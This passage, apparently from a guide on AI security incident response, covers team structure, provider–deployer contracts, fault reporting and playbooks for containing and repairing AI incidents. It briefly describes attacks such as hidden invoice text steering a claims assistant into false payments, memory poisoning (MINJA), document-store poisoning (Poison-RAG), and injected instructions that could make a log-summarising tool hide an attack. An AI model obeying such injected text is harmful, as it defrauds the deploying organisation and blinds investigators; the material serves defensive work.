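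Even a reliable rise in downloads would reveal little about safety, because it would not show whether anyone had read the limitations or chosen a more suitable model. A good model card should sometimes reduce downloads by warning people that the model is wrong for their purpose. For example, an insurer might choose another model because the card excludes decisions about insurance claims.

Karen Boyd studied engineers who work with training data. Her 2021 paper, which *Right the docs* (2023) cites in a study of voice datasets, concludes that datasheets help them notice and understand ethical issues in the data. This is better evidence that datasheets serve their purpose than a download count would be. But an engineer who notices a problem may lack the time or authority to fix it, so the finding is evidence only that datasheets help with the first step towards a safer system.

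### A compulsory model card that regulators repealed

American health care is a larger test of whether people use documentation. From January 2025, a federal rule required suppliers of certified health-record software to provide standard information about AI tools that help clinicians make decisions. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) puts the requirement at 31 items for each tool. These included the tool's intended use, intended patients, known risks and how it was validated, according to a letter from the California Attorney General's Office (2026).

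The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, expected clinicians to use this information. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), it urged them to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

In October 2026 ONC abolished the requirement, with effect from 28 December. It relied partly on reports from developers that most clinical users had not engaged with the documentation (The National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). When the agency first proposed the repeal, it also said it had no publicly available evidence of benefits to patient care, such as deficient or untested algorithms being removed or an algorithm being tested on local data (Healthcare Dive, 2025).

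This is weak evidence that the cards were useless. The reports of low interest came from developers, who bore the cost of producing the cards. The agency also announced its proposal only about a year after the rule came into force, which left very little time to study the rule's effect on patients.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep requiring the cards, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that the repeal would leave them to vet AI tools themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Hospitals had little reason to give up cards they didn't have to write, but their objections suggest that some buyers valued the information.

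Both accounts could be true. A doctor with a patient in the room has no time to read about training data and usually didn't choose the software. A purchasing committee might read the same card once, before signing the contract, and reject the tool, but a count of clinicians who open the card would not include that use.

Hospitals will now have to ask for the information themselves. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that contracts will cover many of the requirements dropped from certification and advises hospitals to review their agreements.

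### Why might documentation have so little effect?

Often no specific person is responsible for reading the documentation. ONC addressed its advice to clinicians in general, and no single clinician had a duty to follow it. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, a survey of people who build AI systems, found that their organisations' leaders rarely made transparency a priority, and that there was a noticeable gap between the information respondents provided and what they would find useful themselves. An organisation can address this by requiring someone to use each document when making a specific decision. For example, the insurer could require its buyer to record, before signing, which intended uses and attack results in the provider's card justify the choice of model.

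Readers may also have learned to distrust old records, but the audits provide little evidence of this because they recorded what documents contained at one moment and did not check them against the product in use. A deployer can do that check itself. Once a quarter, someone at the insurer could compare ten entries in the deployment record with the assistant's actual settings. If three are wrong, a responder shouldn't rely on the rest.

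There is better evidence that companies publish what suits them. Nine of the 30 agents in the index had published capability scores, often without safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes general principles but only selected evidence. Readers who expect the evidence to be selective have good reason to ignore it, even if some of it is sound.

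Asking companies for information can help, though results differed between the two indexes. The model companies released a good deal of new information when researchers requested formal reports in 2024. But when Staufer and colleagues invited the companies behind the 30 agents to correct their entries, only four made substantive comments. A customer who has not yet signed a contract has more influence than a researcher, and should use it.

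### Do records pay off in audits and incidents?

Defenders of documentation can reply that these studies measured the wrong things. An organisation writes a deployment record largely for rare occasions, such as an audit, a customer's complaint or a fault outside working hours. Download counts don't measure the time saved when an investigator uses the record two years later to find the right model version in five minutes instead of two days.

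The argument is reasonable, but none of these studies measured whether documented systems had fewer wrong deployments, whether investigations finished sooner or whether buyers chose better products. The closest thing to an official finding is ONC's statement that it knew of no public evidence of such benefits in health care.

Whether a record pays for itself depends on the system. Suppose the insurer's record takes 80 hours a year to maintain at 60 euros an hour, or 4,800 euros. If the record lets a responder withdraw the assistant's payment permission a day sooner, it saves at most 5,000 euros, the payment function's daily cap. On that basis alone, the insurer would need almost one such incident a year to break even. The record is worth more if it also helps to settle disputes and answer auditors, and far more for a system with no cap. An out-of-date record could also do harm by sending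 the responder to the wrong control.

An organisation could measure part of the benefit of documentation without waiting for a real incident. It could randomly assign staff to two groups, give both the same invented fault, and let only one group see the documentation. Comparing how long each group takes to find the right off switch, and how many wrong ones it tries first, would be more informative than counting completed fields.

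## How is an AI security response team organised?

Good records can help a responder find the correct off switch, but someone must also be on duty, recognise the problem and have permission to act. An organisation can arrange this in three main ways, which differ in how much AI expertise is available when an alarm goes off.

| Arrangement | Who handles an AI incident | Where it suits | Main weakness |
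|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI team | Full-time staff who work only on AI incidents | A model provider, or a company with hundreds of agents | Two teams have to pass cases to each other |
| AI specialists in the existing security team | Two or three responders with extra training, alongside their colleagues | A deployer with its own security team and several important AI systems | The specialists can't be on call every night |
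| Small core with a call list | One or two incident leaders, who phone model owners, lawyers and communications staff | A deployer with few AI systems | The people on the list have other jobs and may not answer |

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written under the standards body OASIS, recommends a team of AI engineers, data scientists, security analysts who know AI, legal and compliance experts, business managers and communications specialists. Very few deployers can keep all of these people on call at night, so even a large team will need a list of people to phone. If the insurer has eight security staff, it could train two of them in AI incidents and put the head of claims software, a lawyer and a press officer on the list.

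Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, would add human resources to the response team. He expects breaches of company policy and misguided AI behaviour to cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions, and malicious attacks the rest, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. The article gives no basis for this forecast. But if it is roughly right, many incidents will involve an employee or a badly chosen permission, and the team will need managers as much as forensic analysts.

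### Does AI need a team of its own?

The best argument for a dedicated team is that AI incidents leave unfamiliar evidence. After an ordinary break-in, responders study login records and network traffic. After an AI incident, they also need the standing instructions, the user's prompt, the retrieved documents, the model's settings and every tool call. The Coalition for Secure AI stresses saving the model's raw output, because the same input may not produce it again. A responder who doesn't know this and resubmits the insurer's hidden-text invoice a few times after a fraud might well see only correct refusals and clear a faulty system.

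It is also harder to tell who or what is at fault. Grant Deffenbaugh of the Software Engineering Institute asked in a comment to NIST whether the blame lies with a designer who failed to foresee a problem, an operator who maintained the system badly or a user who gave it an unsuitable task. If the claims assistant pays a false claim, the cause could be the invoice, the standing instructions, a new model version or the payment function. Responders need some knowledge of models to test these possibilities one at a time. Porter points out that there may be no attacker, so responders may also have to give up their usual first question, which is how the intruder got in.

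Opponents of a separate AI response team object to the handover between teams, because nobody knows at the start whether an alarm is an AI incident. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, combined two conventional software flaws with a prompt injection. In a company with two teams, each might have received only half of the evidence.

A full-time AI response team may also have too little work. In Cobalt's survey, only about one organisation in five reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year. Round-the-clock cover takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40 and takes holidays. At a typical deployer, they could go years without a serious case, although false alarms and near misses would take up some of their time.

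A second team also tends to buy its own log store and alarm system, which costs money and scatters the evidence. Most organisations seem to be avoiding this. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals by Zeltser and Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made specially for AI. This approach is common but not necessarily sufficient. The parts of an agent least likely to have dedicated controls were its credentials, the data flowing through it and the software connecting the model to its tools. Respondents most often named the credentials and the data as their biggest worry.

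For most deployers, the case against a separate AI response team is stronger. AI specialists within the security team bring most of the same knowledge, without the need to hand incidents over to another team. But they won't always be available, so every security officer on duty must know how to stop the system and save the evidence before phoning one of them. A model provider may receive reports of faults in the same model from thousands of customers, which is enough work for a full-time team.

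### Who is in charge of AI security now?

Survey results differ on who leads AI security. Zeltser and Yu asked who was accountable for decisions about it. In a 2026 poll, the professional association ISACA asked who bears ultimate responsibility for AI (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*). Security Magazine reports a third survey, by the AI security company Acuvity. The table gives the share of respondents who named the chief information security officer (CISO), along with other common answers.

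| Survey | Respondents | CISO | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeltser and Yu | Over 300 security professionals | Most common answer, but under half | Shared with no main owner, one in eight; not yet decided, one in eight |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 people in audit, governance, security, privacy and technology | 13% | Board or executives, 28%; chief information or technology officer, 18%; don't know, 20% |
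| Acuvity | Not given by Security Magazine | 14.5% | Chief information officer, 29%; chief data officer, 17%; infrastructure teams, 15% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions and samples. A security professional asked about security decisions will naturally think of the CISO, while a question about ultimate responsibility for AI suggests the board. The results are closer on how many organisations lack a clear answer. A quarter of Zeltser and Yu's respondents had no single person accountable, and a fifth of ISACA's did not know who was responsible, though some of the latter may simply not have been told.

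Zeltser found that respondents whose organisations had not decided who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. The undecided group was small, and the lack of an owner may not be the cause, because a company that barely uses AI would have little reason to appoint an owner or buy controls.

The consultancy Deloitte says that no single function can manage every AI risk from end to end, but warns against letting shared responsibility make it unclear who is accountable. An organisation can share routine work and still name one person to take charge during an incident.

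### Who declares, investigates and speaks in public?

The Coalition for Secure AI offers a responsibility table that organisations can adapt. It distinguishes between the person who does a task, the person accountable for it, those who give advice before a decision, and those who are only kept informed. The incident commander leads the response.

| Task | Accountable | Does the work | Gives advice | Kept informed |
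|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineer | Nobody | Legal, communications |
| Investigate the cause | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications |
| Take the model offline | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
| Speak in public | Legal | Communications | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Write the final report | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal, communications | Nobody |

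Declaring an incident is a separate task because it changes what people may do. Before then, the claims software team would look into a puzzling payment when it had time. Afterwards, it can drop other work, wake colleagues and stop the deletion of logs. Legal staff are accountable for public statements partly because reporting duties vary so much from place to place. All 50 American states, for example, have their own data breach notification laws.

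The table has two weaknesses for a deployer. It has no column for the business owner, who knows what will stop working if the model goes offline, even though the framework puts business managers on the team. It also puts the AI engineer in charge of the investigation, and at a small company that person may have built the faulty system. The insurer could ask the head of claims software to explain the system and a trained security officer to lead the investigation. It would also have to decide who fills the engineer's role for the model itself, since none of its staff trained it.

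### The authority to switch a system off

Under the framework's table, legal staff give advice before the model goes offline. That makes sense for a planned shutdown lasting weeks, which might breach a contract with customers, but waiting for advice is risky at night if nobody can reach the lawyer. The insurer's deployment record therefore lets either the duty claims manager or the duty security officer act alone to withdraw the payment permission, and the lawyer hears about it afterwards.

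Someone with this authority may still hesitate, because a false alarm would publicly embarrass them. An organisation can help by deciding in advance how likely an attack must be to justify stopping payments. Suppose stopping the assistant's payments for a day costs the insurer 400 euros in overtime, while a real attack could take 5,000 euros in that day, the most the payment function allows. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 8% (400 divided by 5,000). To spare the duty officer this calculation at night, the insurer could adopt a written rule that two unexplained payments within an hour are enough to stop payments, and that nobody will be criticised for following it.

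A hospital that uses an AI system to sort urgent cases would weigh a shutdown differently, because a sudden stop could itself harm patients. It might let one person turn off a single function but require two people to stop the whole system. It should also have staff ready to run the fallback before giving anyone this authority.

It should be harder to switch the system back on than to switch it off, because by then there is time to think and the people whose work has piled up will be pressing for a quick return. The framework's table does not include this decision, but its recovery advice calls for senior managers' approval at key stages.

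Many organisations have not prepared for any of this. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. This doesn't mean that 56% of organisations can't act quickly, because an auditor might not know something that a colleague does. But the person on duty must know. A company that bought an agent with no documented way to stop it would have to devise its own, such as cancelling the agent's credentials.

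### What must provider and deployer settle beforehand?

The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, safety training and standard safeguards, and for the security of the computers that run it. Deployers manage the prompts and the information the model receives, filter their own application's inputs and outputs, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

Prompt injection isn't clearly the responsibility of either company. If hidden text in an invoice triggers a false payment, the provider's model followed the text, but the insurer gave the model the invoice and the power to pay. The companies could argue for months about who should bear the loss. The contract should therefore require each side to hand over what the other needs straight away, and state that doing so is not an admission of fault. The framework does not go into contract terms, but the insurer's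 could look like this.

| Subject | What the contract must settle | The insurer's invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which records the provider keeps, for how long, and how soon it hands them over | Model version and filter decisions for every request; kept for 12 months; delivered within 24 hours |
| Preservation | Who can stop routine deletion | Either side's security desk, by email, with immediate effect |
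| Contacts | Who answers outside office hours | A security desk on each side, which the other phones twice a year as a test |
| Notice from the provider | How soon it reports a breach or a serious fault | 24 hours after it suspects that a breach affects the insurer's data |
| Notice from the deployer | When it reports an attack that may work on other customers | Two working days, and the provider may warn others without naming the insurer |
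| Emergency changes | Whether the provider may block or alter the service without warning | It may act at once but must phone at the same time |

The time limits depend partly on the law. European data protection law gives the insurer 72 hours from learning of a reportable personal data breach to notify the regulator. If the provider took five days to deliver its logs, the insurer would have to send its first notification without them and largely guess at what had happened.

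Logs also raise a privacy problem. Because the assistant reads medical notes, the insurer may want its provider to delete prompts as soon as the model has answered. The provider will then have no prompts to hand over, so the insurer must keep its own copy and tightly limit who can open it.

The supply chain often involves more than two companies. The framework counts base model developers, agent developers and model hosts as providers, which may be three separate businesses. A deployer that rents a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the developer. It should at least find out whether the cloud company will pass an urgent question on to the developer at night. Small deployers will often have to accept standard terms, but they can compare these before choosing a supplier and note which questions remain unanswered. Porter recommends that companies handle AI incidents in the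 same process they use to assess suppliers.

### The team at Carnegie Mellon

The best-known dedicated team is the AI Security Incident Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also runs the CERT Coordination Center for software vulnerabilities. The team began work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The institute announced it on 28 November.

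The team's official remit, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, is to respond to AI threats and incidents and lead research on how to do so, for everything from lifestyle products to critical infrastructure. In 2024 the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described a narrower focus on systems of interest to defence and national security organisations. The institute is a federally funded research centre, which helps explain this focus.

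The team has four parts: an incident response group, a set of tools for finding vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them, and a service that follows developments in the field. Its members include system administrators, network engineers, threat researchers and AI practitioners. The team lead must be able to explain technical matters to the people affected. Apart from the AI practitioners, most of these roles exist in any large security team. McIlvenny and Touhill took the rules of engagement from ordinary cyber security and expected at least 20% of the structure to change.

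At the RSA security conference in 2024, after about six months of full operation, the team presented eight lessons. Some support extending existing teams, particularly the lessons that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that established security processes should evolve to cover AI. Others support hiring specialists, because the complexity of AI systems made faults harder to sort and diagnose, and the tools for finding vulnerabilities were not yet good enough. The team also concluded that AI developers need their own training in secure development and that red-teaming throughout development can find serious weaknesses early. Infosecurity Magazine lists these lessons without the cases behind them, so readers have to take them largely on trust.

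Neither the magazine nor the university's announcements give the number of cases the team has handled. In an interview for Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, a representative said the team shares information with over 3,900 companies. This measures its contacts, and its workload could be far smaller. Without case numbers, a company can't use the team as evidence of how many AI responders it needs.

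Carnegie Mellon's team also does a different job from a company's own team. As a coordinator, it collects reports of faults, finds out which products they affect, and arranges for the suppliers to repair them and tell the public. It has no power over anyone's systems, so only the insurer's own staff can stop the claims assistant. Afterwards, they might report the case to the coordinator if the cause was a component that other companies also use. The coordinator could then warn suppliers the insurer doesn't know about.

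### How do reports arrive from outside?

An outsider may well be the first to find a fault. In data from 113 CISOs, IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. A disclosure policy tells outsiders where to send a report, what testing the company permits and when to expect a reply. The company should also promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith.

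Some people will report a security incident without realising it. A customer may complain of receiving a stranger's medical notes, and the insurer's call centre has to know where to send that complaint. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a flaw, which could allow a system to break a safety or security policy, from an incident, which has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The medical notes are an incident and need attention at once, but a message explaining how hidden text deceives the assistant describes a flaw, and a staff member can read it in the morning.

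Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI faults, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only 3 accepted anonymous reports, 9 allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. It was often hard to tell which faults a channel accepted. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three under its vulnerability programme. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know some of the channels existed.

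People who report faults want a short form, while the people who fix them want detail. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name. A deployer could ask for the time of the conversation and look up the rest in its own logs. The form should also tell people not to attach material that is illegal to possess, such as images of child sexual abuse. Only one of the 12 channels included guidance on this.

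Longpre and colleagues built their own system, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. In their comparison, it covers more kinds of information than any existing form, which is to be expected because they designed it to fill the gaps they had found. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can now pass from FLARE-AI into the CERT Coordination Center's platform, where its staff and the AI team review them. This matters most for a flaw in a widely used model, because the flaw might affect dozens of products whose makers the reporter could not contact individually.

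#### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports. In *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, Bozdemir reports that valid AI-related submissions to HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, rose by 210% in a year. The number of researchers working on AI doubled over the same period. This would explain much of the rise, but not all, because the number of reports roughly tripled. HackerOne gives only percentages in this summary, and it earns money when companies open bounties.

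A bounty for AI faults needs stricter definitions than usual, because the company and the finder may disagree about whether a jailbreak that works once in 200 attempts is valid. The insurer could pay only for a demonstrated outcome, such as money arriving in a test account, that occurs at least twice in 20 attempts. It would have to provide a test copy of the system so that nobody practises on real claims. A bounty makes sense only if staff can repair the faults it uncovers, because paying for more reports would lengthen any existing backlog.

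#### Why vulnerability numbers fit AI badly

Security staff identify known faults by their numbers in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each number refers to one fault in stated versions of a product, so staff can match a supplier's warning, a scanner result and a repair record to the same fault. CVE numbers work well for ordinary bugs in AI software but less well for a model's behaviour, which may go wrong only some of the time, change when the provider updates the model, and have no complete repair. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak that works on 40 models should get one number or 40.

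As a result, counts of AI faults on the CVE list differ widely. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* searched the entries for AI-related words and found a rise from 168 in 2024 to 330 in 2025. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counted 2,130 for 2025, more than six times as many, but found a smaller rise of 34.6%. Both groups work for security vendors. Talos also warns that the list does not capture jailbreaks or the extraction of training data, so a company that watches only CVE numbers will miss much of what a red team looks for.

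*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) divides CVE entries more helpfully, into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those that involve attacks on AI itself. An insurer can handle a supply-chain fault through its normal update process, but someone has to test whether an attack on the model works on its claims assistant.

Researchers disagree about how to fill the gap. Some hold that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. They think improving the CVE list's rules matters more than creating a rival list. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee instead proposed a separate process, called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, because the existing one was not designed for the problems of machine learning. *Position* (2024), a paper on the same mismatch, proposes an independent body to oversee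 AI incident reporting and guide affected organisations. It also identifies difficulties that any system would face, such as protecting trade secrets in data and models and getting the right company to accept responsibility for a fault.

The outcome-based view fits the insurer's main finding, since a payment function that trusts the model is a fault regardless of what the attacker wrote. It fits biased or harmful answers less well, because no security boundary has failed. For now, the existing CVE list seems likely to expand. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wants AI developers more involved. It also mentions claims that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software faults, so the people who process CVE reports may soon be much busier with bugs that AI has found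 in ordinary software.

#### Sharing bodies

Coordinators report faults to the companies that can fix them. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, record what went wrong so that others can learn from it. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) circulates warnings among its members, often in confidence. The American government's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* supports both this idea and adding standards for AI vulnerabilities to the CVE list. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and would benefit from better warnings.

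Companies worry that sharing details of an incident will expose trade secrets or invite lawsuits. The insurer could send other insurers the same limited description of the hidden-text attack that it sent to its provider, which would be enough for them to test their own assistants. The two trained security officers would be well suited to writing such warnings and reading incoming ones, and this would give them regular practice between incidents.

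## How does a response team handle an AI incident?

A response team works in stages, which start before an incident. Security teams long took these stages from a 2012 guide by NIST: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, removal of the cause and recovery; and review. NIST has since replaced that guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The new guide says that incidents used to be rare and usually ended within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. It therefore recommends that organisations share lessons during an incident instead of waiting until it ends. It groups the work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

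The new guide leaves out detailed procedures because they change too often for a fixed document. The Coalition for Secure AI provides some detailed procedures for AI systems. It refers to the six functions but organizes its workflow around the older stages, which are easier for responders to follow at night.

| Stage | What stays the same | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Named roles, phone numbers, tested backups | Logs must include prompts and retrieved documents |
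| Detection and analysis | Someone checks the alert and rates its severity | The same input may produce a different output, and there may be no attacker |
| Containment | Stopping the harm comes first | The team can often withdraw one power and leave the rest running |
| Removal of the cause | The team closes the way in | The cause may be a sentence in a stored document, and the model may have no patch |
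| Recovery | The team restores clean copies and monitors them | One successful test proves little, so monitoring lasts longer |
| Review | The team writes a timeline and assigns improvements | The incident becomes a new red-team test |

### Preparing playbooks and logs

A playbook is a prepared sequence of steps for one type of incident. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that each one cover how to recognise the incident, how to rate it, whom to notify, how to contain and repair it, and what to tell people. The coalition's sample playbooks use CACAO, a format that lets software carry out some steps and people carry out others.

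In its sample playbook for prompt injection, the team first identifies where the injected text came from. If a user typed it, the team suspends the session. If it came from a retrieved document, the team filters or removes the document. If it was in the agent's own configuration, the team takes the agent offline. In all three cases, the team then alerts security staff and records the event. The playbook has no step for finding and reversing what the agent has already done, so the insurer would have to add one that lists every payment made since the text arrived.

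A playbook is of little use without the right logs. The table adapts the coalition's list of what they should contain.

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time and session number | Which steps belong together? |
| User or machine identity | Who or what made the request? |
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | What did the model read? |
| Retrieved documents, as they were at the time | Did one of them contain the attack? |
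| Raw output | What did the model answer? |
| Tool calls, with their values and results | What did the agent do? |
| Versions and settings of the model | Did anything change before the incident? |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insufficient security incident response* warns that without records of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, an organisation may be unable to prove what happened or which data an attacker reached. The organisation also has to keep these records long enough. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a company discovering that someone has been exploiting its AI assistant for three weeks. If the company deletes logs after 14 days, it no longer has those from the first week.

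Keeping records for a long time conflicts with privacy, and Microsoft advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident. The insurer could keep its restricted copy of the prompts for 90 days, and after that keep only the records of versions, tool calls and payments.

Some incidents begin where there are no logs. Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) works through an indirect prompt injection in an AI tool the company had not approved. For approved products, the supplier may provide a guide to the available evidence. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes one that Microsoft published in June 2026 for its Copilot and Azure AI services.

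The team also needs a list of the credentials each agent uses. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, reports that these credentials are often missing from the inventories responders work from, so responders can't tell what a stolen credential reaches or what will stop working if they revoke it. Saul, who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, says the teams that respond fastest are those that prepared their credentials, logs and containment decisions, not those with more tools or people. He has relevant experience but works for a vendor, and his slides give no case numbers to support the claim.

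### Is it an attack, a design fault or drift?

Logs are useful only if someone or something monitors them. The Coalition for Secure AI describes the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, in which an intruder took data on more than 106 million people. The bank had logs of the intrusion but learned of it from an outsider. Microsoft recommends monitoring AI systems for unusual outputs, sudden increases in user complaints, and changes in behaviour after an update.

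The person who receives an alert must first decide how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because a minor one may then delay a serious one. The number of affected records is a poor measure of how serious an AI incident is. Microsoft points out that a false statement about medicine matters far more than a false answer to a trivia question, even if the model and the fault are the same.

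Because a model's output varies between runs, the saved output from the original run is the main evidence of what happened. Repeating the run on a test copy helps explain why it happened, but a few repeats are not enough. If a document misleads the claims assistant in 15% of runs, there is a 4% chance that 20 repeats will all look normal. The repeats are more informative if the team changes one thing at a time.

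| Possible cause | Typical pattern | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Failures share a document, sender or bank account, and somebody gains | Remove the suspect text and see whether the failure rate falls |
| Design fault | Honest inputs also cause failures, often since launch | Repeat the task with harmless material |
| Drift | Errors rise slowly as invoices or customers change | Run older inputs, which should still work |
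| New model or instructions | Errors rise suddenly on the date of the change | Run the same inputs on the old version |
| Ordinary software fault | The model's request was right but the tool did something else | Compare each tool call with its result |

An incident may have more than one cause. An attacker's document may succeed only because of a design fault, and drift may make a weak control fail more often. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow the causes without isolating a single defect, and that the team must not delay its response while it looks for certainty. For example, the insurer can stop the assistant from reading a document before it knows who sent it.

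Responders may use an AI tool to summarise thousands of log entries. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target these tools too, and recommends running them in isolation. A log of a prompt injection contains the injected instructions, so the tool may follow them and leave the attack out of its summary. An investigator should check the important entries in the original logs.

### Choosing how to contain it

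Containment means preventing an incident from getting worse. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a useful minimum: the team should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if it doesn't know the cause. The times and costs in the table below are estimates for the invented insurer.

| Action | Time needed | Cost to the business | What it may leave unsolved |
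|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool, such as payments | Minutes | Small claims take two days; 400 euros a day in overtime | The assistant still reads hostile documents and drafts letters |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Minutes, if the team has a list | Every function that uses them stops | The agent or an attacker may hold others |
| Require human approval | Minutes if the software already allows it, otherwise days | Staff must check each action | Tired staff may approve bad requests |
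| Return to an earlier model | Hours, if the provider still offers it | Old faults return and connected software may break | Has no effect if the cause is a document or permission |
| Shut the whole system down | Minutes | All assisted work stops | Half-finished tasks need sorting out |

When an AI agent causes an incident, disabling a tool is usually the best first step because it stops a known kind of harm with predictable disruption. Revoking the agent's credentials is better when someone has stolen them or the agent is doing things nobody can explain. Returning to an earlier model makes sense mainly when the trouble began with an update. The team should shut everything down if it can't tell which functions are safe, unless stopping would endanger people.

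Saul has seen customers improvise containment and do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can corrupt records in other systems, and cutting off a document store can bring down every service that searches it. He recommends preparing a decision tree for each component that lists the options, the harm each would do to the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm. Machine learning engineers and business managers should both check each tree.

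Microsoft advises containing an incident before investigating it, while the Coalition for Secure AI advises copying the evidence first. The two conflict only when containment would destroy evidence. The insurer can withdraw the payment permission at once because this leaves the logs and documents unchanged. It should copy an agent's memory before clearing it, unless the delay would cause serious harm.

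A temporary measure also needs an end date. Nelson and colleagues distinguish emergency workarounds that a team must remove within hours, temporary ones that might last two weeks, and permanent solutions. Without an end date, an emergency filter that blocks all invoices from one email provider could still be rejecting honest customers a year later.

### Why retraining is rarely the first repair

Microsoft divides repair into three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs or restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related cases and extends the protection to them. It then changes the model or its classifiers over days or weeks. Microsoft considers lists of blocked phrases useful in the first stage but hopeless as a permanent solution, because attackers change their wording.

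Retraining comes last partly because it is slow, and a deployer that rents its model can't do it. It may also make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and it makes every earlier test result outdated. The main reason is that the model is often the wrong thing to fix. If a payment function accepts an unverified account number, a better-trained model will make losses less frequent but won't eliminate them.

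When a model has been trained on poisoned data, deleting the bad examples from the dataset does not remove what the model has already learned from them. The developer has to return to a version trained before the poisoning or retrain from clean data. Meanwhile, a deployer that rents the model can switch to another version or supplier.

#### Cleaning memories and document stores

Ending an attacker's session may not stop an attack on an AI agent, because false information can remain in the agent's memory. The Coalition for Secure AI describes MINJA, a research attack in which someone with no special access uses ordinary conversation to make an agent save false reasoning. The agent later retrieves that reasoning while helping someone else. In one scenario, false notes tied to a patient's identifier led a medical agent to give the wrong reasons for a treatment.

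A document store has the same weakness. In another research attack, Poison-RAG, altering only the tags that describe items changed which ones a recommendation system showed. Pushing popular items down the ranking proved easier than promoting obscure ones, and the usual measures of search quality did not reveal the change. The coalition's playbooks for such cases lead to roughly the following procedure:

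1. Copy the memory or store as evidence.
2. Isolate the suspect entries so that the agent can't retrieve them.
3. Trace who added them, and look for others from the same source or period.
4. Have a person review the entries, and delete or correct the bad ones.
5. Rebuild the search index from the entries that remain.
6. Search for the deleted material to confirm that it is gone.

The fifth step is easy to forget. Many systems search an index of numerical summaries instead of the documents themselves, so deleting a file may leave its numerical summary, and sometimes a copy of its text, in the index. The team should also look for anything the agent wrote while the bad entry was available, because the agent may have repeated the entry in a summary it saved.

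If the team can't establish when the poisoning began, it may have to restore a backup. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. Restoring an agent's memory won't remove a false entry if the backup was made after the attacker planted it.

### When must the organisation notify others?

Notification deadlines often expire before anyone knows the full cause of an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI names most of the laws in the table below and recommends legal advice, but it gives no deadlines. The table lists the deadlines as originally adopted.

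| Law | Who must notify whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisation responsible for the data, to its data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 25 May 2018 |
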